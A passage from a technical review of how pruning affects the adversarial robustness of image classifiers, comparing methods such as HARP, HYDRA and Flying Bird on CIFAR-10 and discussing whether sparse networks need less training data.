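| Flying Bird | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| HARP | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |

At 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning with LAMP was more robust than five of the ten published methods in the benchmark, although it chooses weights without using information about the attack. Piras and colleagues also found that few publications had compared their methods with such a simple baseline. Some earlier improvements credited to robustness-aware pruning may therefore have come from a better allocation of weights across layers.

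Removing individual weights usually did less harm than removing whole filters. At 90% sparsity on ResNet-18, HARP had a robust accuracy of 45.4% with unstructured pruning and 41.6% with structured pruning. TwinRep was an exception, with 42.9% for unstructured and 44.3% for structured pruning. The rankings also changed with the attack size. Among HYDRA, HARP and Flying Bird, HARP was the most robust to small attacks, Flying Bird to attacks close to 8/255, and HYDRA to larger ones. A method may therefore rank first on a benchmark with a single attack size because its developers tuned it for that size.

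A literature search found no comparable benchmark from 2025 or 2026. Two earlier findings held up under AutoAttack. Careful pruning loses only a few points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, and most methods lose much more at 99%. The claim that pruning generally improves the robustness of an adversarially trained network did not hold up on CIFAR-10.

### The missing learning curves

All these comparisons use a fixed training set. To measure sample complexity directly, one would train dense and sparse networks on training sets of increasing size and plot robust accuracy against size. Schmidt and colleagues drew such curves for dense networks on SVHN. The search found no such curves comparing dense and sparse networks.

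HYDRA varies the number of images used to choose the pruning mask. When VGG-16 was pruned to 99% sparsity, the search gave poor masks until it had about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and more images beyond that improved robust accuracy considerably. The adversarial training before the search and the fine-tuning after it always used the full training set, so the experiment doesn't measure how much data the whole procedure needs. It does show that finding a good mask takes data, which any estimate of the data saved by sparsity would have to include.

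Two other HYDRA experiments allow a rough comparison between two amounts of training data. Sehwag and colleagues pruned VGG-16 networks trained with the 500,000 additional images, and networks trained with an older method that apparently used only the 50,000 labelled images. Both tests used PGD.

| Training data | Dense | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training set | 44.2 | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.9 |
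| With 500,000 additional images | 51.9 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |

With less data, the networks at 90% and 95% sparsity are slightly more robust than the dense one. With more data, they are 2.4 and 3.2 points less robust. From the first row to the second, the dense network gained 7.7 points and the 90% sparse one gained 4.4. If the amount of data caused this difference, the dense and sparse learning curves would cross, and sparsity would save examples only for low accuracy targets. But the two rows also differ in the training loss, and the dense network in the first row may have suffered from robust overfitting that early stopping would have prevented.

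A proper test would train networks on several training set sizes with several random seeds, and use early stopping and AutoAttack for every network. It would tune the sparsity separately for each size, because a sparsity that suits 5,000 images may leave too little capacity for 50,000. It would also repeat the curves with ordinary training. If sparse networks needed half as many images both with and without an attack, sparsity would save data, but robustness would still require the same multiple of the data needed for ordinary accuracy.
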